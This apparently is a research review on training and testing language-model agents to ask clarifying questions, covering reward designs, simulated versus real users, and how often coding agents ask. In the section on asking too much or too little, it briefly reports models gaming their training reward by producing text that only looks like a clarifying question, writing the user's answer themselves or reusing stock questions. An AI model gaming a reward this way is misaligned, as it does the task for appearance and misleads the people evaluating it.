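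*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the loss in performance to a mismatch between what users mean and what models infer. The simulated user never objects to a wrong assumption, so the model may take the user's next detail as approval. Having a second model rewrite the conversation as one explicit instruction reduced the loss in tests that included GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2.

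They also argue that better models alone cannot solve the problem, because users leave out information that no model can recover. That is true of many real conversations, but in this benchmark the user can state every detail by the end. Newer models also have smaller losses, which weakens the argument.

Whichever explanation is right, an agent can reduce the problem by adding each answer to the original request and starting again from the combined version. ClarifyGPT does this, as does the method of Kobalczyk and colleagues. It works well for a short program, but an agent that restarted halfway through a large repair would throw away useful work.

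Discarding only the harmful replies would be better, if the agent could identify them. Li and colleagues took 237 conversations that had gone wrong and replaced one reply at a time. On average, this improved the result for 32% of the replies, made no difference for 58% and worsened it for 11%. To find out which replies were harmful, they had to replace each one, finish the conversation again and check the result against a known answer. An agent at work doesn't have a known answer to check against.

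## Training models to ask

Developers can also train the model itself to ask better questions. They may first have to overcome its tendency to guess, which ordinary training helped to create.

### Why preference training may favour guesses

After a language model has learned from large amounts of text, developers usually train it on people's preferences. Raters compare replies to the same message, and training makes the model more likely to give replies like the ones they prefer. Raters typically see only the next reply, so they don't see how the conversation would have gone after a clarifying question.

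*Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2025) uses the example "Who is the highest paid football player?" Someone thinking of soccer expects Cristiano Ronaldo, and someone thinking of American football expects Joe Burrow. A rater with either sport in mind will probably prefer the answer for that sport to a question about which sport the user means, because the answer is complete and correct. Yet only the question would serve both users.

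Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, gave a similar explanation. They added that raters may have different tastes from users, such as preferring long replies. They used a language model to classify 600 requests from OpenAssistant, a public collection of chats, and found that more than 23% lacked an important detail. GPT-4 answered most of these directly.

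They also simulated users who wanted film recommendations and had up to four requirements. A clarifying question received no credit when judged on the first turn alone, because it recommended no films. By the second turn, it had led to better recommendations than a direct answer, especially when the request included at most one requirement.

This evidence fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because Herlihy and colleagues tested GPT-4 only after its preference training. Kuhn, Kobalczyk and their colleagues suspect instead that the training text contains too few clarifying questions, which would produce the same behaviour. GPT-4 was able to ask, and its recommendations for the vaguest requests improved when a prompt told it to ask about important missing details and otherwise to answer.

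### Rating a question by what it leads to

Zhang and colleagues collect the preferences differently. They simulate users who mean different things by the same request, have each one reply to the model's question, and then have the model answer. They rate the question by whether those answers are right. If the model asks which sport the user means, it answers Ronaldo for one user and Burrow for the other. If it asks about the time period, both users reply "Currently" and it answers Ronaldo for both. The ratings therefore distinguish useful questions from useless ones, and also questions from guesses. Models trained on these ratings answered better than models trained on ratings of single replies.

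Other early methods also trained models using the consequences of their questions. *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) had a model question a second model that played the user, then trained it on the questions that made a good final answer more likely. A third model, which knew the user's preferences, wrote the good answers. After two rounds of training, judges preferred the trained model's responses to the original model's on 72% of tasks. *Learning to Clarify* (Chen et al., 2025) trained models on pairs of contrasting actions, one asking a question and the other answering the request.

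A simpler approach is to train the model on examples of good questions. For ClarifyCoder, Wu and colleagues had Gemini rewrite programming problems to make them ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory, and write a clarifying question for each. Training on these examples raised the rate of asking by 40 percentage points and the rate of good questions by 30. But models don't reliably learn when to ask from examples. In two of the experiments below, models trained only on examples either never asked or gained little from asking.

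### What the newer methods reward

Most newer methods use reinforcement learning. The model makes several attempts at the same request, each receives a score called a reward, and training makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. The reward therefore determines which questions the model learns to ask. The table compares five designs.

| Method | What earns the reward | When | Point of comparison |
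|---|---|---|---|
| CIGAsk | The reply makes the correct answer more likely | After each question | The same conversation without the reply |
| CIGAsk, second part | Asking only when the request is ambiguous | At the end | A label in the training data |
| Information gain | The reply makes the user's true goal more likely | After each question | The conversation before the question |
| CLEAT | A better score on the finished task | At the end | The same agent carrying on without that question |
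| Recovered details | Hidden details that appear in the final description | At the end | Other attempts at the same request |
| CLARITI | Relevant questions that the user can answer | Before the work starts | The full and shortened versions of the request |

*Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (2025) describes an earlier reward for questions that bring out information the user hadn't volunteered. A Qwen 2.5 7B model trained with this reward beat OpenAI's o3-mini by 18% on automatic measures. Human judges also favoured its questions and the outlines it then wrote.

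### Making the correct answer more likely

CIGAsk, the system in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, trains a model to answer questions about financial tables and text. In one example, the user asks for the "operating loss carryforward amount", and the table gives figures for both 2018 and 2019. The user means 2019, so the correct answer is 73,260. A frozen copy of the model, which doesn't change during training, estimates the probability of the correct answer with and without the user's reply:

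reward for a question = 0.3 × [ln P(correct answer, with the reply) − ln P(correct answer, without it)]

The difference in brackets has a minimum of −0.5 and a maximum of 2. The probabilities in this table are invented.

| Question | Reply | Probability of 73,260 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Which period are you asking about?" | "As of December 31, 2019" | 0.2 → 0.8 | 0.3 × ln 4 = 0.42 |
| "Could you provide more context?" | "I'm asking about the operating loss carryforward" | 0.2 → 0.2 | 0 |

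This reward uses the reply the simulated user actually gave, whereas expected information gain (EIG) averages over the replies a user might give. The reward scores only questions, so it can't teach a model that never asks any. CIGAsk therefore adds 0.3 for asking at least once about an ambiguous request, and subtracts 0.3 for asking about a clear request or not asking about an ambiguous one. Answering a clear request directly earns no bonus. The model also earns up to 1 for the accuracy of its final answer.

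In the example, asking about the period and then answering correctly earns 1 + 0.42 + 0.3 = 1.72. A lucky guess earns 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, and a wrong guess earns −0.3. The vague question earns 0.3 even if the final answer is wrong, so the model still has some incentive to ask it. These totals show only the incentives, because CIGAsk rescales the rewards before training on them.

The next table gives results for Qwen2.5 7B on 1,952 requests from PACIFIC, a financial question-answering benchmark. The score measures how closely the words of the final answer match those of the correct answer, and 1 is a perfect match.

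| Version | Score | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt: answer directly | 0.31 | 0% | 0% |
| Prompt: always ask first | 0.18 | 100% | 100% |
| Prompt: choose whether to ask | 0.48 | 33% | 41% |
| Trained on examples only | 0.58 | 0% | 0% |
| CIGAsk, accuracy reward only | 0.68 | 9% | 4% |
| CIGAsk, without the asking bonus | 0.74 | 17% | 4% |
| CIGAsk, without the reward for replies | 0.74 | 76% | 17% |
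| CIGAsk, all rewards | 0.80 | 87% | 26% |

The bonus had the largest effect on whether the model asked, and the reward for replies made the answers after a question more accurate. But the model also asked about 26% of clear requests, and only about 16% of PACIFIC requests are ambiguous. If the test set has the same share, the model asked about clear requests in about 22% of all cases and ambiguous ones in 14%, so roughly three in five of its questions were unnecessary. With the same training, Gemma 2 9B asked questions in response to 81% of ambiguous requests and only 3% of clear ones, so the reward doesn't always lead to this many unnecessary questions.

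With Gemma, CIGAsk scored 0.77, while the method of Berant and colleagues, which penalises questions and long answers, scored 0.73. With Zephyr 7B, CIGAsk scored 0.71 and the method of Chen et al. scored 0.68. These comparisons are only rough because the competing scores come from the original papers, which used different test procedures. For example, half of Berant and colleagues' test set was ambiguous.

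### Rewarding progress towards the user's goal

*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* applies a similar reward to agents that use tools. Its clarifying model, Qwen3 1.7B, can ask a question after each tool call. Each training example includes a written description of what the user wants. The reward is how much the question and reply raise the log-probability of that description, averaged over its tokens (the pieces of text a model processes). The reward for not asking is zero, so the model should stay silent when a question would only add distracting text.

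The model trained on 500 retail conversations from τ-bench. In the test, five agents attempted 115 new retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. Each pair of figures shows the share of tasks completed without a clarifying model and with the trained one.

| Agent | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 16.5% → 18.3% | 14.3% → 17.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 23.4% → 24.3% | 14.0% → 18.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31.3% → 33.9% | 40.0% → 46.0% |
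| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 36.5% → 37.4% | 30.0% → 42.0% |
| GLM-4 32B | 6.1% → 7.0% | 24.0% → 26.0% |

All ten results improved with the trained model, which asked an average of 1.2 questions per task. An untrained Qwen3 8B asked more than twice as many questions and slightly lowered success on average. The trained model's gains in retail were only one to three tasks per agent, so their consistency is better evidence than their size. The paper reports an average gain of 3.7 points, but the figures for the five agents average 3.4.

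Missing information also explained few of the failures. Even when it was given the full request at the start, Qwen3 8B completed only 20% of retail tasks and 16% of airline tasks.

The choice of reward mattered most when the domain changed. A version that rewarded questions for their quality, as judged by a language model, matched the main method on retail tasks with Qwen3 8B, but on airline tasks it lowered success from 14.3% to 8.0%. Another version rewarded a high final probability of the user's goal without subtracting the probability before the question, so the model could earn a high reward where the goal was already obvious. This version lowered success in both domains.

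The two information rewards use different judges. CIGAsk uses a frozen copy of the model, while the tool-use method uses the model as it changes during training, so that the reward reflects the model's current beliefs. When CIGAsk was tested with the changing model as judge, its score fell from 0.80 to 0.61, and it asked about only 23% of ambiguous requests. The tool-use reward rose steadily, so a changing judge doesn't always fail, but a frozen one still seems safer for a new system.

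### Rewarding a better result

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, apply the idea of value of information (VoI) to training. In their example, an agent is choosing between two flights that are run by the same airline but arrive at different times, so it should ask about the user's arrival deadline, not their favourite airline. CLEAT measures what each question adds:

value of a question = average task score after asking − average task score after carrying on

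Suppose an agent picks the right flight in 50% of attempts when it continues unprompted, 90% when prompted to ask about the deadline, and 50% when prompted to ask about the airline. Asking about the deadline raises the success rate by 0.4 and asking about the airline raises it by 0, so these are the two questions' values. If training then teaches the agent to ask about the deadline unprompted, it succeeds in 90% of attempts either way, and the value of prompting it to ask falls to 0. CLEAT therefore keeps remeasuring the values as the agent improves.

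It does this by running several attempts from the same point in a conversation, with the same hidden goal. It uses the results to train the agent and a small controller that predicts the value of each question on a fixed list. Once trained, the controller asks the question with the highest predicted value if that value is above zero. The user's effort in answering lowers a question's value only if the benchmark's score includes that effort, so on other benchmarks the controller may ask a question even when the expected improvement is tiny.

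The table compares CLEAT with other ways of training Qwen3 4B, and each figure is the average of three training runs. The information-gain method is Huang and colleagues' version of the tool-use reward above.

| Test | Untrained | Examples only | Information gain | Final score only | CLEAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 26.7% | 50.5% | 43.8% | 42.3% | 63.7% |
| τ²-Bench, airline | 23.8% | 25.8% | 25.0% | 24.3% | 35.0% |
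| τ²-Bench, retail | 20.9% | 26.8% | 18.0% | 27.5% | 32.5% |
| τ²-Bench, telecom | 20.0% | 21.8% | 22.1% | 24.2% | 24.9% |
| IN3, whether to ask | 65.7% | 77.5% | 66.7% | 66.1% | 84.0% |
| AskBench, missing details | 38.7% | 43.9% | 42.9% | 39.7% | 48.4% |

CLEAT had the highest average in all ten of the paper's tests. Its advantage in travel planning is clear, but several others are no larger than the variation between training runs. One of the baselines, which measures uncertainty about the user's intent without training, reached 33.3% on the airline tasks. On IN3, an agent that always asked would beat CLEAT, because about 88% of requests in that test set need a question.

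A more direct comparison of information and results changed only the rule for choosing which questions to try during training. Compared with no guidance, choosing them by information gain helped in four tests but lowered success in airline and telecom tasks. Choosing them by predicted value did better than both information gain and no guidance in all six. This supports the distinction between learning about the user and improving the task, at least when the number of turns is limited.

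### Recovering hidden details

M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, also reward what the assistant produces after its questions. They trained Qwen3 8B as an assistant that questions people who want an image. A language model splits a detailed description of a photograph into separate facts, hides 1 to 15 of them, and writes a short request from the rest. The assistant questions a simulated user, then writes its own description. Its reward is the share of hidden facts that this description contains, so recovering three of six earns 0.5.

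When allowed one question per hidden fact, the trained assistant recovered 78.2% of the facts and the untrained one recovered 27.7%. When neither could ask questions, the trained assistant recovered 13.6% and the untrained one 14.8%. Training therefore improved the assistant's questions and its use of the answers, but did not improve its guesses.

M R and colleagues then tested the assistant with 76 people over 456 rounds. Each person looked at a photograph, wrote a prompt to recreate it, and answered as many questions as they liked, up to 15.

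| Average per round | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.9 | 2.8 |
| Words in questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Seconds | 534 | 440 |
| Gain in the image's similarity to the photograph | 0.009 | 0.016 |

The trained assistant got better results in less time and with fewer questions, but its questions were about 21 words longer and people's answers about 17 words longer. The training setup may explain this, because it limited the number of questions but not their length. The study can't show whether people stopped sooner because they were satisfied or because the long questions tired them. People could also look at the photograph throughout, so they usually had an answer, while someone describing an image they have only imagined doesn't always have one.

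### Which facts matter, and which users know

Running a coding agent to the end for every question a model asks in training would take too much compute. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) instead identified what makes a question useful in software repair and used those properties as a reward.

They used reviewers' notes on 112 unclear GitHub issues to sort the missing information into six categories. To see which mattered, they removed one to three categories of information from complete issues and had an agent attempt 700 of the shortened versions. It succeeded on 23.7% of them, compared with 43.8% of the complete issues.

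They then used Shapley values, which credit each category with its average contribution to predicted success. In an invented example, the predicted success rate is 20% with neither an error message nor a software version, 35% with only the message, 25% with only the version and 45% with both. The message adds 15 points by itself and 20 when the version is known, so its Shapley value is the average, 17.5 points. The version's Shapley value is 7.5 points.

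The table gives the resulting weights, along with the share of each model's questions about each category in the final test.

| Category | Weight | GPT-5 | CLARITI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error information | 0.340 | 10.2% | 26.4% |
| Implementation details | 0.184 | 16.4% | 12.3% |
| Version and environment | 0.163 | 19.5% | 16.1% |
| Steps to reproduce | 0.143 | 30.2% | 19.6% |
| Expected behaviour | 0.105 | 21.5% | 16.7% |
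| External references | 0.065 | 2.2% | 5.5% |

An error message may help most because it can show which part of the code failed. This ranking is tentative, since the margins of error overlap. It also conflicts with the results of Kim and colleagues, who found that removing the desired behaviour did more harm than removing reproduction steps and other extras.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues argue that the most commonly missing facts aren't the most useful ones, but their frequencies are inconsistent. In their text, expected behaviour was missing from 65% of the unclear issues and error information from 33%, but their table swaps the two figures. If the table is right, error information is both the most commonly missing fact and the most useful one.

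A question about an important fact is still useless if the user doesn't know the answer. To study this, the team had GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 nano ask questions about 500 shortened issues. A question counted as answerable if the full issue contained the answer and the shortened one didn't. Four features were more common in answerable questions:

| Feature | Easier to answer | Harder to answer |
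|---|---|---|
| Asks for evidence | "Share the stack trace" | "What is the middleware execution order?" |
| Asks for a precise fact | "Which Python version?" | "What is the optimal version?" |
| Asks for something small | A 10-line script that shows the problem | A description of the entire architecture |
| Asks for something the user can do | Run a test and share the output | Predict the effect of restructuring the code |

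The differences were small, and the full issue is an imperfect guide to what a person knows. For example, someone could run a test and report its output even if the original issue didn't include it.

The reward for a set of questions is the average of four scores between 0 and 1:

reward = ¼ × (new + specific + answerable + relevant)

"New" is the share of questions that the shortened issue doesn't already answer. "Specific" is the share that don't repeat each other or resemble questions asked about other issues. "Relevant" is the average weight of the categories the questions cover. If more than half the questions fail either of the first two checks, the whole set scores zero. Without the first check, the model could ask for an exit code that the issue already states and get credit for an answerable question. The relevance weights are averages over many issues, so a question about an error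 counts the same whether or not an error message would help with that issue.

The team trained Qwen3 8B with this reward and called the result CLARITI. In the test, each model could ask one set of questions before a separate agent, Seed OSS 36B, attempted 250 shortened issues.

| Method | Issues resolved | Questions | Share answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 22.4% | – | – |
| CLARITI, trained on examples only | 24.2% | 1.5 | 38% |
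| CLARITI, without the answerability score | 24.4% | 2.5 | 34% |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 | 34% |
| CLARITI, without the relevance score | 32.0% | 2.2 | 39% |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 | 37% |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 | 37% |
| Full issue | 41.6% | – | – |

CLARITI, a small model, matched GPT-5 while asking 41% fewer questions. The paper reports that its success rate was 88% of the rate achieved with the full issue, but it closed 75% of the gap between asking nothing and having the full issue. Nearly two-thirds of its questions had no answer in the full issue.

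One issue described unexpected spaces in a PDF. CLARITI asked for screenshots, an example that reproduced the problem, and software versions. GPT-5 asked, among other things, whether the spaces came from "TeX glue", a typesetting detail that few users would know. CLARITI was weaker than GPT-5 when identifying the missing information required a deep understanding of the code.

It is less clear why the answerability score mattered so much. Removing it lowered success by 12 points but reduced the share of answerable questions only from 37% to 34%, and the model trained on examples had a higher share but benefited very little. Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude that unanswerable questions harm the agent by cluttering its context. But the version without the score still did slightly better than asking nothing, so the result is equally consistent with unanswerable questions being useless but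 harmless.

### Asking too much or too little

Training a model to ask questions can fix one problem and create another. CIGAsk with Qwen2.5 learned to ask about many clear requests, while the image assistant asked too little when it could decide when to stop. Its average score for recovering hidden details was then 7 to 13 points lower than with a fixed number of questions. It had never practised stopping, because during training it always asked one question per hidden detail unless the user stopped first.

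Training with an impatient simulated user didn't help either. When tested with impatient users, an assistant trained with them recovered 65.9% of the details, compared with 69.1% for one trained with patient users.

Models sometimes produce text that only looks like a clarifying question. Without its bonus for asking, CIGAsk more often wrote the user's answer along with the question, or just restated the request. After its first stage of training, CLARITI reused stock questions for unrelated issues, so its reward compares questions across issues.

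### Dependence on the simulated user

CLARITI trains without a simulated user because a model scores its questions against the shortened and full issues. The other four designs depend on a simulated user's replies. If that user is too helpful, it may reveal its whole goal when asked vaguely for more information, and the model learns that vague questions work. The information-gain method therefore uses a strict simulated user that reveals a fact only when asked a specific, relevant question.

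Wrong replies from the simulated user cause the opposite problem, because a good question then earns little or no reward. CIGAsk's developers replaced GPT-4o as the simulated user with two smaller models. With Qwen2.5 7B, the score barely changed. With Qwen2.5 3B, it fell from 0.80 to 0.68, and the trained model asked about only 46% of ambiguous requests. In eight conversations the developers checked by hand, the 7B user's reply matched its intended meaning every time, while the 3B user's reply did so only once. For example, when asked which expense it meant, the 3B user named research and development, although its instructions specified selling and administrative costs.

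CLEAT also needs to restart a conversation from the same point many times, which is impractical with real people. Developers can instead train models with these methods in simulation and then test the result with users, as M R and colleagues did.

### Transfer to other tasks

A model trained to ask clarifying questions in one setting may not ask them at the right times in another. CIGAsk's paper says that its method transfers across datasets, but its developers retrained the model for each of the three main datasets. They also tested the model trained on PACIFIC on general-knowledge questions without retraining it. It asked for clarification on 9.4% of questions from NQ Open, including "Which year are you asking about?" when a question mentioned "this month". The paper presents this low rate as restraint. But 79% of the questions in another dataset built from the same original collection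 are labeled ambiguous, so the model may have missed many ambiguous questions.

Other results are more encouraging. The information-gain method improved performance on airline tasks after training only on retail tasks, CLEAT did best in two games it hadn't trained on, and CLARITI was trained and tested on issues from different software projects. In each case, the new tasks were similar to the training tasks. The image assistant has been tested only on images.

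Models can also ask better questions without training. On household planning, REVOIR, which requires no training, outperformed a model trained for that task. The trained models in these experiments mostly have between 1.7 and 9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), far fewer than the leading models. Smaller models have more to gain from training, and it is unclear how much these rewards would improve a model that already asks good questions.

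## How real users answer, and how simulated users differ

Most of the experiments described so far used simulated users instead of people. Whether their results hold for people depends on how the researchers built the simulated users and on what people do when an agent asks them a question.

### How a simulated user is built

A simulated user is usually a language model prompted with the conversation, the hidden details of the task and some rules for replying. These rules determine how much an assistant can learn by asking a question.

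When Gulati and colleagues let models choose when to ask, they used the most generous rule, under which the simulated user returned the deleted text whatever the question was. *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) uses a much stricter rule. Its simulated user gives the stored answer only if the question means the same as a stored reference question, and otherwise replies "irrelevant". If the hidden detail is that a list-search function should return a position, "Anything else I should know?" gets the answer under the first rule. "What will you do with the result?" would probably get "irrelevant" under the second, although a person's reply might well show that a position is needed.

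Few simulated users can say "I don't know". The one in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* knows what the request meant and dismisses any question that its background information doesn't cover. The one that M R and colleagues built states no preference when its description doesn't cover the question, and it did this in 15% of the answers they audited. It rarely volunteered anything, but 31% of its answers contained two or more hidden details. Neither behaves like a user who has a preference but would have to look something up to answer.

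Researchers also try to remove mistakes from simulated users' replies. In *SWE-Clar* (2026), a test of building new software from incomplete requirements, a second model checks the simulated client's replies. *ABISS* (2026), a test of database questions, discards replies that leak hidden information. A manual audit found that 99% of the questions its simulated user treated as relevant were relevant. Annotators for *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026) found no fault in 97.5% of its simulated user's dialogues. These checks make a test fairer and easier to repeat, but they measure whether the simulated user follows its instructions, and a real person who forgets or misstates a requirement would fail them.

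### People in the customer's role

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks and compared them with 31 simulated users, using the same agent throughout. The table shows the share of each kind of message.

| Kind of message | People | GPT-4o as the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
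| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expresses uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Changes strategy | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulated customers also tended to give their name, email address and order number at once, whereas a person might just ask for help with a return. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. That difference is based on τ-bench's automatic scoring, which people often disagreed with. They judged 70.6% of the conversations scored as failures to be successes, and 33% of those scored as successes to be failures or only partial successes. The participants were also acting out written instructions, so they knew what they were supposed to want.

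Changing only the model that plays the user can change an agent's score. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that a GPT-4o agent completed 67.0% of τ-bench's retail tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5.

They then gave people 18 of the tasks, three from each of six difficulty levels, ranging from tasks the agent had never completed with a simulated customer to tasks it had always completed. By design, the agent's average on these tasks with simulated customers was 50%. With participants in the United States, it completed 45.2%. The gap was larger at some levels. With people, the agent completed 30.8% of the tasks it had never completed in simulation, and only 39.0% of those it had completed 60% of the time. Chance may explain part of this, because five simulated runs per task are too few to measure difficulty well.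 The agent also completed 50.6% of tasks with white speakers of Standard American English but 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, a difference that tests with one standard simulated user cannot reveal.

A simulated user that is harder to work with isn't necessarily more realistic. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) describes UserLM-8b, a model trained on real users' messages. It repeated and left out more information than models prompted to act as users, and GPT-4o did worse as an assistant when talking with it. But on Zhou and colleagues' 100-point scale of likeness to people, UserLM-8b scored 62.0, while the best simulated user scored 76.0 and one group of people measured against another scored 92.7. UserLM-8b sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. Prompting GPT-5-mini to imitate the ways people were found to differ from simulated users lowered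 its score from 70.9 to 64.6. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) also found a large gap outside customer service, for 24 simulated users on coding and writing tasks.

### Asking for the facts that change a plan

Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, studied both the agent's questions and people's replies. Their benchmark, Ask2Decide, has 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles or assigning nurses. The agent gets a request and incomplete records. An operator, either a person or a simulated user, knows facts that the records lack, such as "vehicle 1 must be back at the depot by 10:00". The agent can ask questions before it submits a plan, and can revise a rejected plan twice.

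A solver, which is a program that finds the best plan mathematically, determines whether each fact matters. A plan's loss is 0 if it is the best possible and 1 if nobody could carry it out. Otherwise the loss is the share by which the plan falls short of the best one, up to 1. The value of a fact is then

regret = the smallest value, over all plans, of max(loss if the fact is false, loss if the fact is true)

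Suppose the cheapest plan costs 100 but is impossible if vehicle 1 has to return early. Another plan costs 120, works either way, and is the best if the vehicle has to return early. The first plan's worst loss is 1 and the second's is 0.2, so the regret is 0.2. Unlike value of information, regret can be calculated without probabilities because it depends only on the worse case.

Tang and colleagues also included "twins", facts of the same form that don't change the best plan, such as an early return for vehicle 2. An agent that reasons about its plan should ask about vehicle 1 first. The table shows results with a simulated operator. The last two columns give the share of each kind of fact that the agent learned before its first plan.

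| Model | Questions per task | First plan impossible | Loss of first plan | Loss if told every fact | Facts that matter | Twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 0.60 | 0.03 | 52% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 0.80 | 0.06 | 39% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 0.82 | 0.26 | 43% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 0.98 | 0.17 | 3% | 0% |

The models could solve most of the problems once they had the facts. The three models that regularly asked questions were only slightly more likely to learn a fact that mattered than its twin. On 17 of the larger tasks, they were no more likely to do so. GPT-6.1 Sol, for example, asked an average of 11.2 questions per task and learned 37% of the facts that mattered and 39% of the twins.

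This test is harder than ordinary work because the operator answers only questions about a specific object. The rule stops an agent from collecting every fact with one question, but it also means the operator won't answer "Any other constraints today?", which a real dispatcher probably would. The results therefore show that models are poor at working out which particular facts could change a plan, but the models might do better with a helpful colleague.

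### What people said after a wrong plan

Nineteen people played the operator in 79 sessions on 22 of the tasks, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the agent. They weren't experts in routing or staffing, so they could see the hidden facts, a check of each plan and optional hints. After a wrong plan, 43% of their replies rejected it or gave a hint without stating the fact that would correct it. A simulated operator with an ordinary prompt left out that fact in 7% of its replies after a wrong plan. People's replies were also about a third shorter.

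Tang and colleagues used these sessions to calibrate a second simulated operator, CalOp, which produces each reply in three steps:

1. **Behaviour:** a program decides at random whether to accept, reject, hint or correct, using the rates at which people did each. It also sets a length and a maximum number of facts.
2. **Content:** a language model selects the facts that the agent's message literally asks about.
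3. **Wording:** the language model writes a reply of the chosen length, with people's replies from other tasks as examples of style.

CalOp left out the correcting fact in 48% of replies after a wrong plan. Its average difference from people across 11 measures of how it replied was about half that of the ordinary simulated operator. This comparison included some of the sessions used to build CalOp, so it may overstate how closely CalOp matches people.

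It is less clear whether agents get the same results with CalOp as with people. Tang and colleagues compared the final plans, which were about equally good with people and with either simulated operator. But the benchmark's main score is for the first plan. On the 22 tasks, 33% of first plans were impossible with people and 48% with the ordinary simulated operator. In a separate run on 24 tasks, 16 first plans were impossible with CalOp and 14 with the ordinary operator. The two tests used different settings, but they provide no evidence that calibration closed the gap between simulated operators and people.

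Calibration also reproduces an average user more easily than any particular one. The simulated user in *JumpStarter* (2024), a planning assistant, is based on 16 recorded sessions in which people saved about 75% of the drafts they received. When the developers predicted each session's save rate from the other sessions, they were off by about 21 percentage points on average.

### When people step in

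People can also give an agent information without being asked. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, had 20 people each complete 20 web tasks with an agent that they could pause or override at any step. Half of the tasks were assigned, and half were the participants' own.

People stepped in to correct errors, for example when the agent chose a location filter before it had finished a product search. They also took over when a website was too difficult for the agent, or to prevent a mistake they couldn't undo. Finally, they stepped in when the agent's actions didn't match their preferences. Sometimes the agent had ignored a stated limit, such as shoes under $100. In other cases the person hadn't stated the preference. For example, someone who asked for toothpaste might mention a brand only after seeing the agent choose a different one.

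Guo and colleagues sorted the participants into four groups:

| Pattern | When they stepped in | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Hands-off | Rarely | The agent finished the task |
| Takeover | Seldom, and usually late | The person kept control |
| Hands-on | Often, and fairly late | Control passed back and forth |
| Collaborative | Selectively, and earlier | The person handed control back |

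They set the sorting method to find four groups, so the number of groups isn't a finding. The differences between the groups do matter for an agent that states an assumption and carries on, because a hands-off user may never see the assumption.

Guo and colleagues then trained models to predict when a person would step in, so that the agent could ask at those moments. Training raised Gemma 27B's accuracy from 24% to 85%, but always predicting that nobody will step in is also 85% accurate. On a measure of correct timing, the trained model scored only slightly higher than Claude 4 Sonnet without this training (0.303 versus 0.293). Sixteen people rated an agent that used such predictions 36.8% higher than earlier participants had rated the original agent. Twelve of the 16 had never used the original, so this is weak evidence of an improvement.

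### Preferences that form during the work

The toothpaste example is a problem for most of the methods described earlier. Kobalczyk and colleagues assume a set of solutions that the user would accept, and value-of-information methods predict the answer that each interpretation implies. Both treat the user's intention as fixed from the start, so a question only has to reveal it.

Users may answer a question before they have decided what they want. For example, a user might say the list-search function should give "an error, I suppose" when an item is missing, then see their program halt and want an empty value instead. If the agent ruled out all the other programs after the first answer, it has discarded the one the user wants. Allowing for random mistakes in the answers doesn't fully solve this, because the user may repeat the same answer until they have seen a result.

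*DiscoverLLM* (2026) raises this objection to earlier training methods. It cites research on design and writing in which people find out what they want by working on the problem, and it gives its simulated user an internal state that develops during the conversation. Even a simulated user whose requests change may have a fixed goal. Tack and colleagues built their conversations backwards. They took a complete task with a known answer as the final request, then invented earlier versions that could have led to it. This allows automatic scoring, but the user always arrives at a goal the researchers chose in advance.

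An agent can probably still ask early about things a person already knows, such as a deadline or a budget. For matters of taste, showing the person a quick draft or a pair of contrasting examples may get a more reliable answer than asking a question, if the agent can easily undo the work.

In coding, users' overall goals seem fairly stable. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions between developers and coding agents. A language model classed users as changing their goal in 4.6% of the sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code, and in 8.0% of the others. The most common type of user kept the same goal and corrected the details. Users also reacted to plans. Presenting a finished plan was the agent's last step in 14.7% of the turns that users interrupted, although such steps made up only 0.1% of the agents' tool use. It therefore seems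 reasonable to assume that the goal is fixed in most coding sessions, but much less reasonable to assume that the details are.

### How often deployed agents ask

The best field data also come from coding, but the two main sources conflict. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Baumann and colleagues found that users interrupted more often than Claude Code asked, in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns compared with about 3%.

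Different ways of counting may explain much of this. Baumann and colleagues seem to have counted uses of Claude Code's question tool, which would miss questions written in ordinary text. Anthropic used Claude to classify why sessions paused, and those reasons can include far more than missing requirements. The users also differed, since SWE-chat includes only developers who agreed to publish their sessions.

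The table gives the most common reasons in Anthropic's data.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or add technical details it lacked | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
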